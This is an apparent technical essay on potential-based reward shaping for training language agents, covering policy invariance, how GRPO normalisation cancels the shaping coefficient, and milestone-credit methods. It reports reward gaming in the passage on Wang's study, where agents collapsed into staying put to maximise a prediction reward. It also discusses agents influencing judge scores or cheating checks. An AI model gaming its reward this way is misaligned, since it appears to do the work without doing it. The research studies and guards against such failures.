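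For example, let Q₀ = 0, α = 1/2 and γ = 1, and suppose both agents make the backup. The agent with shaping raises its estimate for that action by 1/2 × (1/3 + 0 − 0) = 1/6. The agent without shaping receives no reward, but its estimates for the next state start at 1/3, so it also raises its estimate by 1/2 × (0 + 1/3 − 0) = 1/6. The two agents' estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in s. They therefore behave the same under any rule that depends only on differences between action estimates, such as always taking the action with the highest estimate.

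A potential can therefore slow learning in the same way as poor starting values. Wiewiora points out that a learner whose starting values are too low may need time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal even once. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that starting values matter even when Φ is the optimal value function. On a 25 × 25 grid, agents whose tables started at −1 or 1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. Agents that started at 0 improved quickly but took long to settle, while those that started at 0.01 avoided this delay. Müller and Kudenko recommend adding a constant to Φ in all non-terminal states, which corrects for unsuitable starting values and leaves the best policy unchanged.

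*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict, because both learners must see the same samples. The equivalence also requires a fixed potential. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) use the agent's current value estimate, multiplied by a weight, as the potential, and prove that no fixed potential has the same effect. At γ = 0.99, their convergence proof covers positive weights only up to about 0.005. The weight that worked best across 40 Atari games was about 2, so the proof does not explain the faster learning they report on those games.

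### Two potentials with the same guarantee

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid-world study shows how much the choice of potential matters when the guarantee is the same. They fixed their conditions, measures and statistical tests before training 160 PPO agents, with 10 random seeds per condition and 3 million steps per run. Each 9 × 9 grid has a barrier with a single opening between the start and the goal. The barrier is a wall in one task and lava, which ends the episode without reward, in the other. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7 × 7 or a 5 × 5 area. The study compares a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal with one based on the length of the shortest path around the obstacles.

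The main measure is the area under the success curve, which is roughly the average success rate over the whole of training:

| Barrier | View | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava | 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall | 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall | 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The shortest-path potential helped on the lava task with both views. Its advantage over no shaping was barely significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple comparisons) and clearer with the smaller view (p = 0.007). In the larger-view lava task, unshaped agents failed mainly because they did not find the opening: in 88% of their timeouts, they had not crossed the barrier. The shortest path leads through the opening, whereas the straight-line distance can draw the agent towards the barrier.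 The straight-line potential gave no gain in any of the four settings and was significantly worse than no shaping on the wall task with the smaller view.

The shortest-path potential did not help on the wall task, which unshaped agents already learned well. With the small view, 3 of the 10 runs using this potential never learned the task, whereas all 10 unshaped runs learned it. The cause is unknown, but it may be that the critic has to learn V − Φ from a small view of the grid, while Φ depends on the agent's position on the whole map.

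In the 20 failed runs with the bonus that ignores falls in the potential, unsuccessful episodes collected an undiscounted bonus of 11.0 to 11.5, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 under the proper straight-line potential. The complete failure of these runs is the study's clearest result, but it comes from tiny grids and agents without memory, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is in language agents.

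The study also found that shaping can make failures more common early in training. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 53% of episodes ended in lava with the straight-line potential, compared with 23% without shaping. The potentials are negative and return to zero when the episode ends, so stepping into lava earns an immediate positive reward. Halfway along the route, the straight-line potential gives about +0.5 for stepping into lava and about +0.12 for the best step towards the goal. An untrained critic does not yet predict that the goal is worth more, so the immediate reward can dominate. The best policy still avoids lava, because the discounted shaping total is the same whether an episode ends in lava or at the goal.

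### Paying each turn only for its own change

Some trainers credit each turn only with its own change in potential, Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ), without using a critic or return-to-go. These credits still add up to −Φ(s₀), but the policy invariance guarantee no longer applies.

Singh and colleagues give a minimal example in which a response has two tokens and the potentials before, between and after them are 0, 1 and 0. The credits are therefore 1 and −1. If the trainer gives both tokens the sum of the credits, both get 0 and nothing changes. If each token keeps its own credit, the update is ∇ log π(first token) − ∇ log π(second token), which makes the first token more likely and the second less likely. Unless the two gradients are multiples of each other, no single credit for the whole response can produce this update.

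The shaping terms change the average update, not just the update from one example, which could be chance. In the credit Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ), the −Φ(sₜ) term is a baseline, so its effect on the update averages to zero. The Φ(sₜ₊₁) term depends on the action, so on average it pushes the policy towards actions that raise the potential on the next turn, regardless of what happens afterwards.

Suppose a backup exists during the migration and the service is running on the old schema, so Φ = 2/3. The agent should stop the service before changing the tables, which lowers Φ to 1/3. If each step is credited only with its own shaping term, stopping the service gets 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, even in a rollout that succeeds, so training makes this necessary step less likely. With return-to-go, the same step in a successful rollout gets 1 − 2/3 = +1/3.

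*CIGPO* (2026) trains agents that read evidence over several turns, and it gives each turn only its immediate reward. A frozen reference model estimates the probability of the correct answer before and after each piece of evidence, and the turn's reward is the change in log probability. This reward is a difference in potential, but the trainer does not sum rewards across turns, so a search that finds nothing but makes the next search possible gets no credit for the later gain.

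Schulman and colleagues show that immediate credit is unbiased in the special case where Φ equals the true value function of the current policy. The change in Φ plus the turn's task reward is then an unbiased estimate of the advantage. In the migration, that value function would be the actual chance of finishing from each state, and stopping the service at the right time would not lower it. State checks measure completed work instead, so credit based on them is wrong to the extent that completed work and the chance of finishing change differently.

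Estimating the true value is possible but takes a lot of compute. Singh and colleagues did this for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. They cut each solution at five points, sampled four continuations from each point and credited each segment with the change in the share of continuations that reached the right answer. After the same number of updates, this method was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than plain GRPO. But 91% of the generated tokens went into the continuations. With equal numbers of tokens it was 14.3 points behind plain GRPO, and with equal training time it was 7.8 points behind. State checks take far less compute, so this overhead is not an argument against them.

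A separate test by Singh and colleagues used problems so hard that 89% of groups had identical outcomes, nearly all of them failures. Plain GRPO gained 2.6 points, while the version with credit from continuations lost 1.7, even though such credit should help most on these problems. The evidence is weak because the test used only three seeds, but it doesn't support the idea that any non-zero signal in an all-fail group is useful.

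Reusing the rollouts in the group is a way to estimate the value of a state with less compute. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) finds all visits to the same observation and uses their average return as that observation's potential. An action then gets credit for moving from an observation with a low average to one with a high average. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. One failed rollout got more credit for opening the closed cabinet than another failed rollout got for going to the cabinet where it already stood. Zheng and colleagues say that their method does not have the policy invariance of potential-based shaping. The averages also include the rollout's own result, so the potentials are not fixed before the action.

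*PGPO* does not solve the all-fail problem either. If no rollout in the group succeeds and the environment gives no other reward, every average and every difference is 0. The method gives its potential-based credit the most weight when no rollout succeeds, but without other rewards that credit is 0.

The table assumes a zero terminal potential, γ = 1 and a potential that the trainer fixes before sampling:

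| How the trainer assigns credit | Shaping's effect on the credit for turn t | Effect on the expected gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One score per rollout, relative to the group | None, because the shift by −Φ(s₀) cancels | None; every single update is also identical |
| Return-to-go | Gₜ becomes Gₜ − Φ(sₜ) | None, but variance can rise or fall |
| Learned critic | None if the critic equals V − Φ | None if the critic equals V − Φ; while it is still learning, Φ acts as an initial estimate |
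| Each turn's own change in potential | The credit is Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) | Changes it, unless Φ equals the policy's true value function and the credit includes the turn's task reward |

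## Can a reward that telescopes still damage training?

In GRPO, a small shaping coefficient often fails to stop shaping from competing with the outcome reward, because the trainer divides every advantage by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the potential Φ lies between 0 and 1 and the trainer multiplies each change in Φ by λ = 0.1. The shaping rewards in an undiscounted rollout then add up to at most 0.1, a tenth of the reward for completing the task. But when all rollouts in a group fail, their outcome rewards are identical and only the shaping rewards vary, so the division makes the advantages about as large as in a group where some rollouts succeed.

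### Why the coefficient cancels

Suppose a trainer keeps λ times the final potential in each rollout's reward, as Hu and colleagues do with λ = 0.25. In an all-fail group, rollout i has the reward λΦᵢ, where Φᵢ is its final potential. GRPO's formula gives

Âᵢ = (λΦᵢ − λ·mean(Φ)) / (λ·std(Φ) + ε) ≈ (Φᵢ − mean(Φ)) / std(Φ)

The coefficient multiplies every term except ε, so it cancels as long as λ·std(Φ) is much larger than ε. Consider four failed attempts at the database migration that end with zero, one, two and three checks true:

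| Final Φ | Reward with λ = 0.1 | Reward with λ = 0.01 | Advantage with either λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 1/3 | 0.033 | 0.0033 | −0.45 |
| 2/3 | 0.067 | 0.0067 | +0.45 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | +1.34 |

The standard deviation falls with the rewards, from 0.037 to 0.0037, so the update stays the same. With the common default ε = 10⁻⁶, λ would have to fall to about 3 × 10⁻⁶ before ε halved the advantages.

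The coefficient λ does affect the advantages in a group that contains a success. If the verifier had accepted the fourth attempt, the attempts with Φ = 0 and Φ = 2/3 would get advantages of −0.649 and −0.505 with λ = 0.1, and −0.585 and −0.570 with λ = 0.01. The gap between these two failures shrinks from 0.14 to 0.015, whereas in the all-fail group it is 1.79 for either λ. Lowering λ therefore weakens shaping only where the outcome reward already gives a signal. At a success rate of 5%, 81% of groups of four contain no success, so lowering λ doesn't weaken shaping in most groups.

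*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) derives this cancellation for rewards that also include a penalty for invalid actions. If the penalties vary much more than the shaping rewards, the advantages depend only on the penalties, and λ again cancels out. λ matters only when the two vary by similar amounts.

### Pooling turns instead of rollouts

If the terminal potential is zero and each rollout gets a single score, all the totals in a group where every rollout fails are equal, so normalisation has no differences to enlarge. But some trainers treat every turn as a separate sample with its own reward. Wang used one that computes a single mean and standard deviation over all turns of all rollouts in a group, so four rollouts of 50 turns each make a pool of 200 samples. The shaping rewards still cancel over each rollout, but the trainer normalises each turn's change in potential and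 never uses the sum.

A larger pool permits larger advantages. Suppose one sample has reward a and the other n − 1 have reward 0. The mean is a/n, and the standard deviation, computed with n − 1 in the denominator, is a/√n. The advantage of the unusual sample is

(a − a/n) / (a/√n) = (n − 1)/√n

which is the largest value any sample can have. It is 1.5 for n = 4 and about 14 for n = 200. In a small pool, one unusual reward raises the mean and the standard deviation used to judge it. In a pool of 200 it has little effect on either.

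Milestone rewards are sparse because most turns complete no milestone. If four failing rollouts reach six milestones of equal value in 200 turns and lose none, each milestone turn gets a normalized advantage of about +5.7 and every other turn about −0.18. Pooling turns concentrates the update on a few turns but does not strengthen it overall, because the average squared advantage is about 1 in any pool.

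Return-to-go credit has a related problem. In an all-fail group, a proper potential adds only noise to the credit. The division makes this noise the same size for any practical λ, so lowering λ doesn't reduce it as it otherwise would.

### The agents that learned to stay put

Wang tested the cancellation on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, mainly on ALFWorld. At each step the model predicted its next observation, such as its location and whether it would see a certain object. A rule-based checker scored the prediction between 0 and 1, and the model received λ times the change in this score since the previous step. Completing a task gave a reward of 10. The study has 74 arms, or separately configured training runs. Before the runs finished, Wang registered predictions about them by publishing cryptographic fingerprints of the predictions.

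On ALFWorld and WebShop, every run that kept this reward and the usual normalisation throughout ended at or near zero success, eleven runs in all. Changing the coefficient did not help the 4-billion-parameter model:

| λ | Typical size of the largest advantages | Final success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | ±9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | ±7.2 | 1.0% |

The following runs used the same model and the same amount of training, and each changed one or two parts of the method:

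| Reward and normalisation | Final success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward, usual normalisation | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward, usual normalisation | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 52.6% |
| Prediction reward, all-fail groups left out of the update | 39.6% |
| Random scores with the same variance, usual normalisation | 23.4% |

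Removing the division restored the success rate, although the trainer still credited each step with its own change in score. Even then, the run without the prediction reward did slightly better.

Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model to find out what it had learned. The model visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. An agent that stays in one place can predict its next observation almost perfectly. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle for theories of the brain as a prediction machine, which must explain why a creature that seeks predictable observations doesn't simply sit in a dark room.

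The collapse reinforces itself. As the agent explores less, it succeeds less often, so more groups contain no success and the prediction reward determines more of the update. In the two runs where Wang tracked it, the share of all-fail groups rose to 100%. By then the predictions were perfect, so their score no longer changed and the shaping reward was zero as well, which left almost nothing to move the agent out of this state. Wang resumed one collapsed run without the division, and success stayed at 0% for another 50 training steps. Gradually lowering λ to zero saved a run only if λ reached zero before the decline began.

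Training can also suffer when outcomes within a group differ only slightly, and all-fail groups are the extreme case. WebShop gives a graded score between 0 and 1, so groups with identical outcomes are rare there, but success still fell from 60.4% to 1.0% on a small product catalogue. Wang attributes this to outcome scores that differ so little within a group that the prediction reward supplies most of the variation.

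The division by the group's own standard deviation also explains which training algorithms failed. Training collapsed with a GRPO variant that groups steps but keeps the division. It did not collapse with three algorithms that omit the division: PPO, a method that only subtracts the average of the other rollouts, and a method that normalises over the whole batch. Each result comes from a single run. PPO reached 37.5%, but Wang reports no PPO run without the prediction reward for comparison. The other two methods finished about 4 and 7 points lower with the prediction reward than without it.

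The evidence comes from one author's preprint, which tested one family of small models with about a quarter of the usual training budget. Most of the arms that isolate a cause used one random seed, and a single validation result can be off by almost 9 points. An error of that size is far too small to explain a fall from about 50% to zero, but it makes the smaller differences uncertain. The potential is also unusual because it scores the model's own predictions, so the agent can raise it by choosing an easy place to predict from. A check on a database schema has no such shortcut, and the study did not train any agent on task milestones.

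### Is a potential that measures real progress safe?

Hu and colleagues discuss Wang's result and agree that λ cancels when no rollout passes, which leaves the potential as the whole objective. They argue that this is safe in their case only because their Φ measures exact progress towards a known correct answer.

Part of this argument is convincing. Wang's random scores cut success by more than half but did not cause a complete collapse, which suggests that the complete collapse also requires a score the agent can raise without doing the task. Hu and colleagues tried 14 ways of cheating on each environment, such as submitting empty files or copying the input, and rejected any environment in which one of them scored above zero. Their scoring is also deterministic, so the same workspace always gets the same score. A judge model may have both weaknesses, because its scores vary and an agent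 may learn to influence them.

Hu and colleagues' potential also handles order better than a simple share of checks passed, because it limits the credit for each milestone to the lowest score among its prerequisites. Suppose four migration attempts all run out of turns. Three have made the backup and started the service on the old schema, so they pass two of three checks. The fourth has made the backup and is halfway through changing the tables, with the service still off, so it passes only one. If the reward uses the share of checks passed, GRPO gives the fourth attempt an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58, for any practical λ, although the fourth may be the closest to finishing. Under Hu and colleagues' rule, if the service check required the new schema, starting the service early would earn nothing and all four attempts would score the same.

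Normalizing advantages within a group amplifies small differences in Φ even when Φ measures progress exactly. If three failed rollouts end at Φ = 0.26 and a fourth ends at 0.27, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the only success in a group of four. The direction of the update may be right, but its size does not reflect how little the rollouts differ.

Singh and colleagues show that a reward can point in a useful direction and still do harm when its weight is too large. They added a normalised process reward to GRPO on mathematics problems, with the same number of updates in every run. Final accuracy was within 3 points of plain GRPO with weights from 0.25 to 1, but 12.4 points lower with a weight of 5. During high-weight training, the model's accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, even though the part of the update that only step-by-step credit can produce stayed closely aligned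 with an independent estimate of the direction that improves accuracy. The setting is different, but the result counts against the idea that a potential is safe just because it measures the right thing.

The training runs of Hu and colleagues may not have tested their reply. In their training recipe, they describe each turn's advantage as its return-to-go minus the group mean at that turn, without dividing by the standard deviation, but their table of training settings refers to the GRPO formula that includes the division. If the trainer only subtracted the mean, λ = 0.25 still limited the shaping signal in all-fail groups, and the healthy training runs are not evidence of what happens when λ cancels.

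Such groups are common in their setting. In a probe of one warehouse task, none of the 192 rollouts, split into 24 groups, passed the verifier. Φ differed within every group, so the potential provided the entire signal. On their evaluation tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model trained with shaping reached a mean graded score of 0.29, compared with 0.25 for outcome reward alone, and did not collapse. The share of rollouts that fully solved a task was 0.07, compared with 0.06, a difference of about one rollout in 90.

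A direct test would compare training with and without the division, using the same tasks and milestone potential, at several values of λ and with several seeds. Another run with some deliberately faulty checks would measure how exact the potential has to be. Hu and colleagues did not tune λ, and their training settings list a single seed.

Until someone runs that test, subtracting the mean without dividing is the safer choice when shaping rewards differ within all-fail groups. Even then, a small λ may not keep the effect of shaping small. Wang uses AdamW, as do Hu and colleagues, and this optimiser scales each update by the recent size of the gradients. If every group failed for a long stretch and shaping supplied the only gradient, this scaling would largely cancel λ again.

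### What the reward costs

A shaping reward can also hold training back by using compute that would otherwise have gone to more updates. Singh and colleagues built a process reward from sampled continuations. GRPO with this reward beat plain GRPO by 1.5 points at equal updates but trailed it by 14.3 points at equal tokens. With 12.25 million tokens, plain GRPO made 584 updates, while GRPO with the process reward made only 50.

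As a rough rule, a reward is worth using only if it improves each update by a larger factor than it increases the compute per update. Singh and colleagues estimate from gradient statistics that the process reward made an update 1.56 times as effective. But each update used nearly 12 times as many tokens and, based on their reported training times, almost four times as many GPU-hours. By this rule, the reward was not worth using on either measure, though the gap was smaller in GPU-hours because a GPU can generate many continuations at once.

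Estimates that took less compute narrowed the gap. With one continuation per point instead of four, the deficit was 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 at equal training time. A small critic that predicted success from the model's internal activations needed no extra tokens and scored within 2 points of plain GRPO at equal tokens. However, it added 23–24% to training time, and both versions of the critic fell slightly behind plain GRPO at equal training time. These results cover mathematics problems and models of at most 4 billion parameters, with single-text answers and no tool use.

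State checks, by contrast, generate no tokens and can run on an ordinary processor. In Hu and colleagues' environments, a frontier model made a median of 41 tool calls in 12.4 minutes, and grading the submitted work took 0.3 seconds. If a check after every call took equally long, the checks would add about 12 seconds, or less than 2% of the rollout. Even a small improvement per update would then make up for the added time.

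Shaping may even reduce the compute needed for each update. Hu and colleagues discard groups whose rewards are all identical and sample new ones until they have eight useful groups. A training step took 16.7 GPU-hours with outcome reward alone and 9.0 with shaping, since fewer groups were discarded. However, this is a per-step comparison, which was misleading in the mathematics experiments, and the outcome-only version also spends compute on every group it discards. In Singh and colleagues' tests on two small models, training with a similar discard rule ended 1.8 points behind plain GRPO at equal tokens.

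Other checks are much slower. A test suite that takes two minutes would add two hours to a 60-turn rollout if the trainer ran it after every turn. If each rollout gets one score that includes its final potential, the trainer needs only one check, at the end. Crediting individual turns requires a check whenever the workspace changes, so it has to improve learning enough to justify the extra checks.

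A fair comparison would give each method the same total budget and measure how often the agent passes the hidden verifier. The budget should include discarded rollouts, processor time for the checks and any time GPUs spend waiting for them. The work of writing and validating the checks should be counted separately, because a developer can reuse the checks across many training runs. The outcome-only baseline also needs a well-chosen learning rate. On one of Singh and colleagues' models, doubling the learning rate raised plain GRPO's score by 1.9 points, more than the process reward had gained per update in their main comparison.

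## Should a milestone pay once when reached, or count only while it holds?

The migration potential used so far counts the checks that currently hold, so an agent that deletes its backup loses reward. Many trainers instead give a first-achievement bonus, which the agent gets when it first reaches a milestone and keeps even if the milestone is later undone. Both rules give the same rewards unless the agent undoes its own work, which can be a mistake or a normal part of a repair.

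### One rollout under three rules

Suppose the agent completes all three checks and then deletes the backup to free disk space, and the rollout ends. The table also includes the simplest rule, which gives a bonus whenever a check turns from false to true.

| Turn | Action | Checks true afterwards | Bonus at every false-to-true change | First-achievement bonus | Change in current-state potential |
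|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | makes the backup | A | +1/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 |
| 2 | migrates the schema | A, B | +1/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 |
| 3 | starts the service | A, B, C | +1/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 |
| 4 | deletes the backup | B, C | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| | Total | | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

If the agent now recreates the backup, the bonus at every change gives another 1/3 and the first-achievement bonus gives nothing. The current-state potential gives +1/3, which cancels the penalty for the deletion.

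Whether the deletion deserves a penalty depends on the task. If the backup was only needed during the migration, deleting it afterwards is reasonable cleanup. If the instructions say to keep it for a month, deleting it sooner breaks a requirement, but the agent still keeps the first-achievement bonus.

### A one-time bonus is a potential with a memory

A first-achievement bonus looks like a different kind of reward, but it is also a difference in a potential. Let m be the set of milestones the agent has reached so far, and treat the pair x = (s, m) as the state. After each turn, the trainer adds to m every check that is true in the new workspace. The new m depends only on the old m and the new workspace, so the pair contains everything needed to compute the next pair's probabilities. Define the potential as

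Ψ(s, m) = |m| / 3

where |m| is the number of milestones in the set. With γ = 1, the difference Ψ(x′) − Ψ(x) is 1/3 for each milestone the agent reaches for the first time on that turn, and 0 otherwise. This is exactly the first-achievement bonus.

A language model wrote the reward functions for Wang and colleagues' grid-world agents. Each function receives a dictionary that persists during an episode and resets before the next one, so the function can record that it has already given the bonus for finding the key.

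Because each bonus is a potential difference, the bonuses sum to (final |m| − starting |m|)/3. Restarting the service adds nothing to m, so it earns no bonus. But m never shrinks, so the bonus is never negative, no matter what the agent destroys. With γ below 1, the exact potential difference also subtracts (1 − γ)Ψ on every turn without a new milestone. A plain one-time bonus omits this subtraction.

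Policy invariance still requires the potential to be zero at the end of the episode, so in the table's rollout the trainer would have to subtract 1 on the last turn. The shaping total is then the same for every policy, so the invariance holds even if the agent cannot see m.

Without that subtraction, the bonus changes which rollouts score highest. Suppose one agent makes the backup, migrates the schema and runs out of turns. Another makes the backup, starts the service on the old schema, stops it, migrates the schema and also runs out of turns. Both end with the same workspace, but the first gets 2/3 and the second gets 1. If every rollout in a group fails, GRPO then reinforces starting and stopping the service. Hu and colleagues avoid this by computing the potential from the workspace alone, so two rollouts that reach the same workspace by different routes get the same reward.

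A bonus that the agent keeps also favours some successes over others. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write subgoals for web tasks, then compared them with the results of runs. Runs that completed every subgoal succeeded 79% of the time. But only 60% of successful runs had completed every subgoal, because the agent sometimes found another valid route. A one-time bonus per subgoal would give the other 40% less reward for the same success. Milestones inferred from rollouts, as in *MileGPO*, have a similar weakness, because crediting them without weighting each by how reliably it accompanies success could add noise.

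The same web-agent study trained a model to act as a potential that depends on the agent's history. The model predicts progress between 0 and 1 from the agent's past actions and the current page. Its training labels come from successful runs and count the subgoals reached so far, with values interpolated between subgoals. Since this count never falls, no label records a loss of progress.

A method called MiRA gives the agent an extra reward proportional to the change in predicted progress. A 12-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 43.0% of 165 web tasks, compared with 35.1% for WebRL, an earlier method. The invariance theorem does not support the study's claim that its subgoal rewards leave the final objective unchanged. The study bases this claim on a separate critic that learns only from task success, but the extra rewards also enter the returns that train the agent, and the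 final potential is not subtracted. The comparison does not vary the rule for rewarding milestones, so the gain could come from other parts of the method.

### Regressions that a task requires

The main objection to current-state potentials is that, on some tasks, the state gets worse before it gets better. Suppose 60% of a coding agent's checks pass, and it must change a function that many files call. The change breaks the build, and Φ falls from 0.6 to 0.1. Eleven turns later, the agent has repaired every caller, all checks pass, and the verifier accepts the work.

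Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, use a reward that would penalise the breaking turn. They rerun a task's acceptance checks after every turn of training and reward the turn with c times the change in the fraction that pass, where c = 0.5. They count only checks that fail at the start, so that an agent doesn't begin with progress it didn't make. Without discounting, the return-to-go of turn t is

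Gₜ = R + c(Φ_T − Φₜ₋₁)

where R is the outcome reward, Φ_T the final potential and Φₜ₋₁ the potential before the turn. The potentials in between do not appear, so the size and length of the dip don't matter once the agent has repaired it. The turn that breaks the build gets 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 1.2, the same credit as if the build had kept working.

The repair turns get 1.45 because they start from Φ = 0.1. This doesn't teach the agent to break builds in order to repair them, because the potential before a turn is only a baseline.

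Other ways of assigning credit do penalise the dip:

| Credit for the breaking turn | Dip repaired, task completed | Same rollout without a dip | Cut off during the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The turn's own change in potential | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Return-to-go, γ = 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | −0.25 |
| Return-to-go, γ = 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.68 | −0.25 |

Discounting matters because the agent loses reward immediately and regains it eleven turns later, when each unit counts for only 0.57. Ma and colleagues tested both discounts on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps where unit tests check whether the agent has completed a request. Success rates were about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points higher with γ = 1 than with γ = 0.95 for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, respectively. They attribute this mainly to rollout length. Discounting gives early turns less credit in longer rollouts, so the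 models learned to skip steps that harder tasks require. They did not measure the effect of temporary regressions.

Their results support crediting progress on the turn where it occurs. The 4-billion-parameter model completed 71.5% of tasks, compared with 66.3% for GRPO and 65.4% for a version that added the same final progress to a single score for the whole rollout. At 35 billion parameters, the lead over the best outcome-only method was just 0.2 points on the same test set. None of the main comparisons used a first-achievement bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether it is better to reward a milestone once or only while it holds.

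A cut-off in the middle of a repair is harder to handle. If the trainer keeps λ times the final potential, as Hu and colleagues do, an agent that stops with a broken build scores lower than one that never attempted the change. Suppose the agent cannot complete the task without the change and has two options. It can leave the code alone and end with 0.6λ, or it can attempt the change, which succeeds with probability q and otherwise ends at 0.1λ. Attempting the change has the higher expected reward if

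q(1 + λ) + (1 − q) × 0.1λ > 0.6λ, or q > 0.5λ / (1 + 0.9λ)

The threshold is about 10% with λ = 0.25, 17% with λ = 0.5 and 26% with λ = 1. Early in training, a model's chance of finishing a long task is often below these values, so the reward can favour leaving the code alone. Ma and colleagues point out that a successful rollout always scores above a failed one under their rule, but the problem remains because the agent is choosing between uncertain attempts. Hu and colleagues note that the preference for success can reverse when a policy's outcomes are random.

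When no attempt in a group succeeds, dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ, so a small coefficient doesn't reduce the penalty for stopping mid-repair. Subtracting the whole potential at the end removes the threshold because both failures then score 0. A first-achievement bonus also removes it, because the agent keeps 0.6λ even if the build stays broken. With either method, however, a failed attempt scores the same whether its build was repaired or left broken.

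A trainer can reduce the penalty and still check the current state. In a coding task, it could compute Φ from the agent's last commit instead of the files the agent is editing. That commit is part of the workspace, so Φ is still a function of the current state. The agent can then break its working copy without losing reward, as long as it commits only when the build works again.

### BEACON: credit for the turns before a milestone

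BEACON, the method that Wang and colleagues tested on ALFWorld and WebShop, treats lost progress differently from both rules. Its detector marks the turns t₁, t₂, …, t_K on which the agent completes a milestone. These turns divide the rollout into segments, each ending with a milestone, plus a final segment for whatever comes after the last one. A turn t in a segment that ends at milestone k gets the reward

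rₜ = R_ms × 0.95^(t_k − t)

where R_ms is a fixed milestone reward. The turn that reaches the milestone gets the full amount, the turn before it 95%, and the first turn of a ten-turn segment 63%. Turns after the last milestone get 0.

The trainer then takes all rollouts that reached the same milestone and subtracts their average reward per turn in that segment from each rₜ. Suppose R_ms = 1 and two rollouts reach a milestone, one in two turns and the other in ten. Their averages are 0.975 and 0.80, so the baseline is their mean, 0.89. The first turn gets +0.06 in the short segment and −0.26 in the long one, and the turn that reaches the milestone gets +0.11 in both. BEACON adds this segment credit to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole rollout, which depends only on the outcome reward.

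The reward formula has no negative values, so it does not penalise regressions. If the agent deletes the backup after the last milestone, the deletion gets a segment reward of 0 and the backup turn keeps its credit. If the agent deletes it just before starting the service, the deletion gets 0.95 × R_ms, because it lies in the segment that leads to the service check. Compared with seven rollouts that start the service directly, the deletion has a segment advantage of about −0.05, the same as reading a file at that point. Only the outcome reward can penalise the deletion further, and only if the rollout fails while another in the group succeeds. The description of the method doesn't specify whether the detector fires again if the agent loses a milestone and then reaches it again.

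BEACON had the highest success rate, shown here as a percentage, in every benchmark. The GiGPO method compares actions that different rollouts take in the same state, and ScienceWorld is a text simulation of science experiments.

| Model | Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 72.8 | 21.1 | 56.8 |
| | GiGPO | 86.1 | 25.8 | 65.0 |
| | BEACON | 91.4 | 45.3 | 75.6 |
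| 7 billion parameters | GRPO | 77.6 | 49.1 | 66.1 |
| | GiGPO | 90.8 | 53.4 | 72.8 |
| | BEACON | 94.5 | 64.3 | 79.7 |

Wang and colleagues used one random seed and 128 evaluation episodes per checkpoint. The smaller model's lead of 5.3 points over GiGPO on ALFWorld is about seven episodes and could be chance, but its lead of 18.6 points over GRPO is too large to be chance. Their large gain on long tasks is also narrower than it sounds, because the figures are identical to those for a single task type, in which the agent has to find and move two objects.

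BEACON depends on the outcome reward. In an ablation without the whole-rollout advantage, the smaller model's success rate fell from 91.4% to 23.4% on ALFWorld and from 75.6% to 67.9% on WebShop. Wang and colleagues explain that milestone credit alone can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later. The drop was smaller on WebShop, where reaching milestones is more closely tied to completing the task.

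The decay also mattered. Success on ALFWorld was 81.2% when only the milestone turn got a reward, and 71.8%, slightly below GRPO, when every turn in a completed segment got the same reward. Cutting the rollouts at random positions gave 74.2%, so most of the gain came from real milestones. With half of the milestones missing, success was still 82.8%. However, the detectors are written by hand for each environment, and Wang and colleagues expect difficulties where subgoals are less clear.

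### Choosing a rule for each milestone

The choice depends on whether the task needs a condition to hold at the end or only needs an event to have happened. The new schema and a working service have to be in place when the agent submits, so a current-state potential fits them. Asking the database owner for permission to take the service offline is an event that a later turn can't undo, so a first-achievement bonus fits. If the owner can withdraw permission, however, having permission is a condition and should count only while it holds.

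Both rules give the same reward for some milestones. For example, once the agent has sent an email, the check that it was sent stays true. When it's unclear whether a milestone is a condition or an event, the current-state potential is safer against faulty checks, because the agent keeps a one-time bonus even if the check passed by mistake.

A single potential can combine the two kinds. Let H be the conditions that must hold at the end and E the events that need only have happened:

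Φ(s, m) = Σ_{i∈H} wᵢcᵢ(s) + Σ_{j∈E} wⱼ[j ∈ m]

Here cᵢ(s) is 1 if condition i holds now and 0 otherwise, [j ∈ m] is 1 if event j has happened, and the weights w add up to 1.

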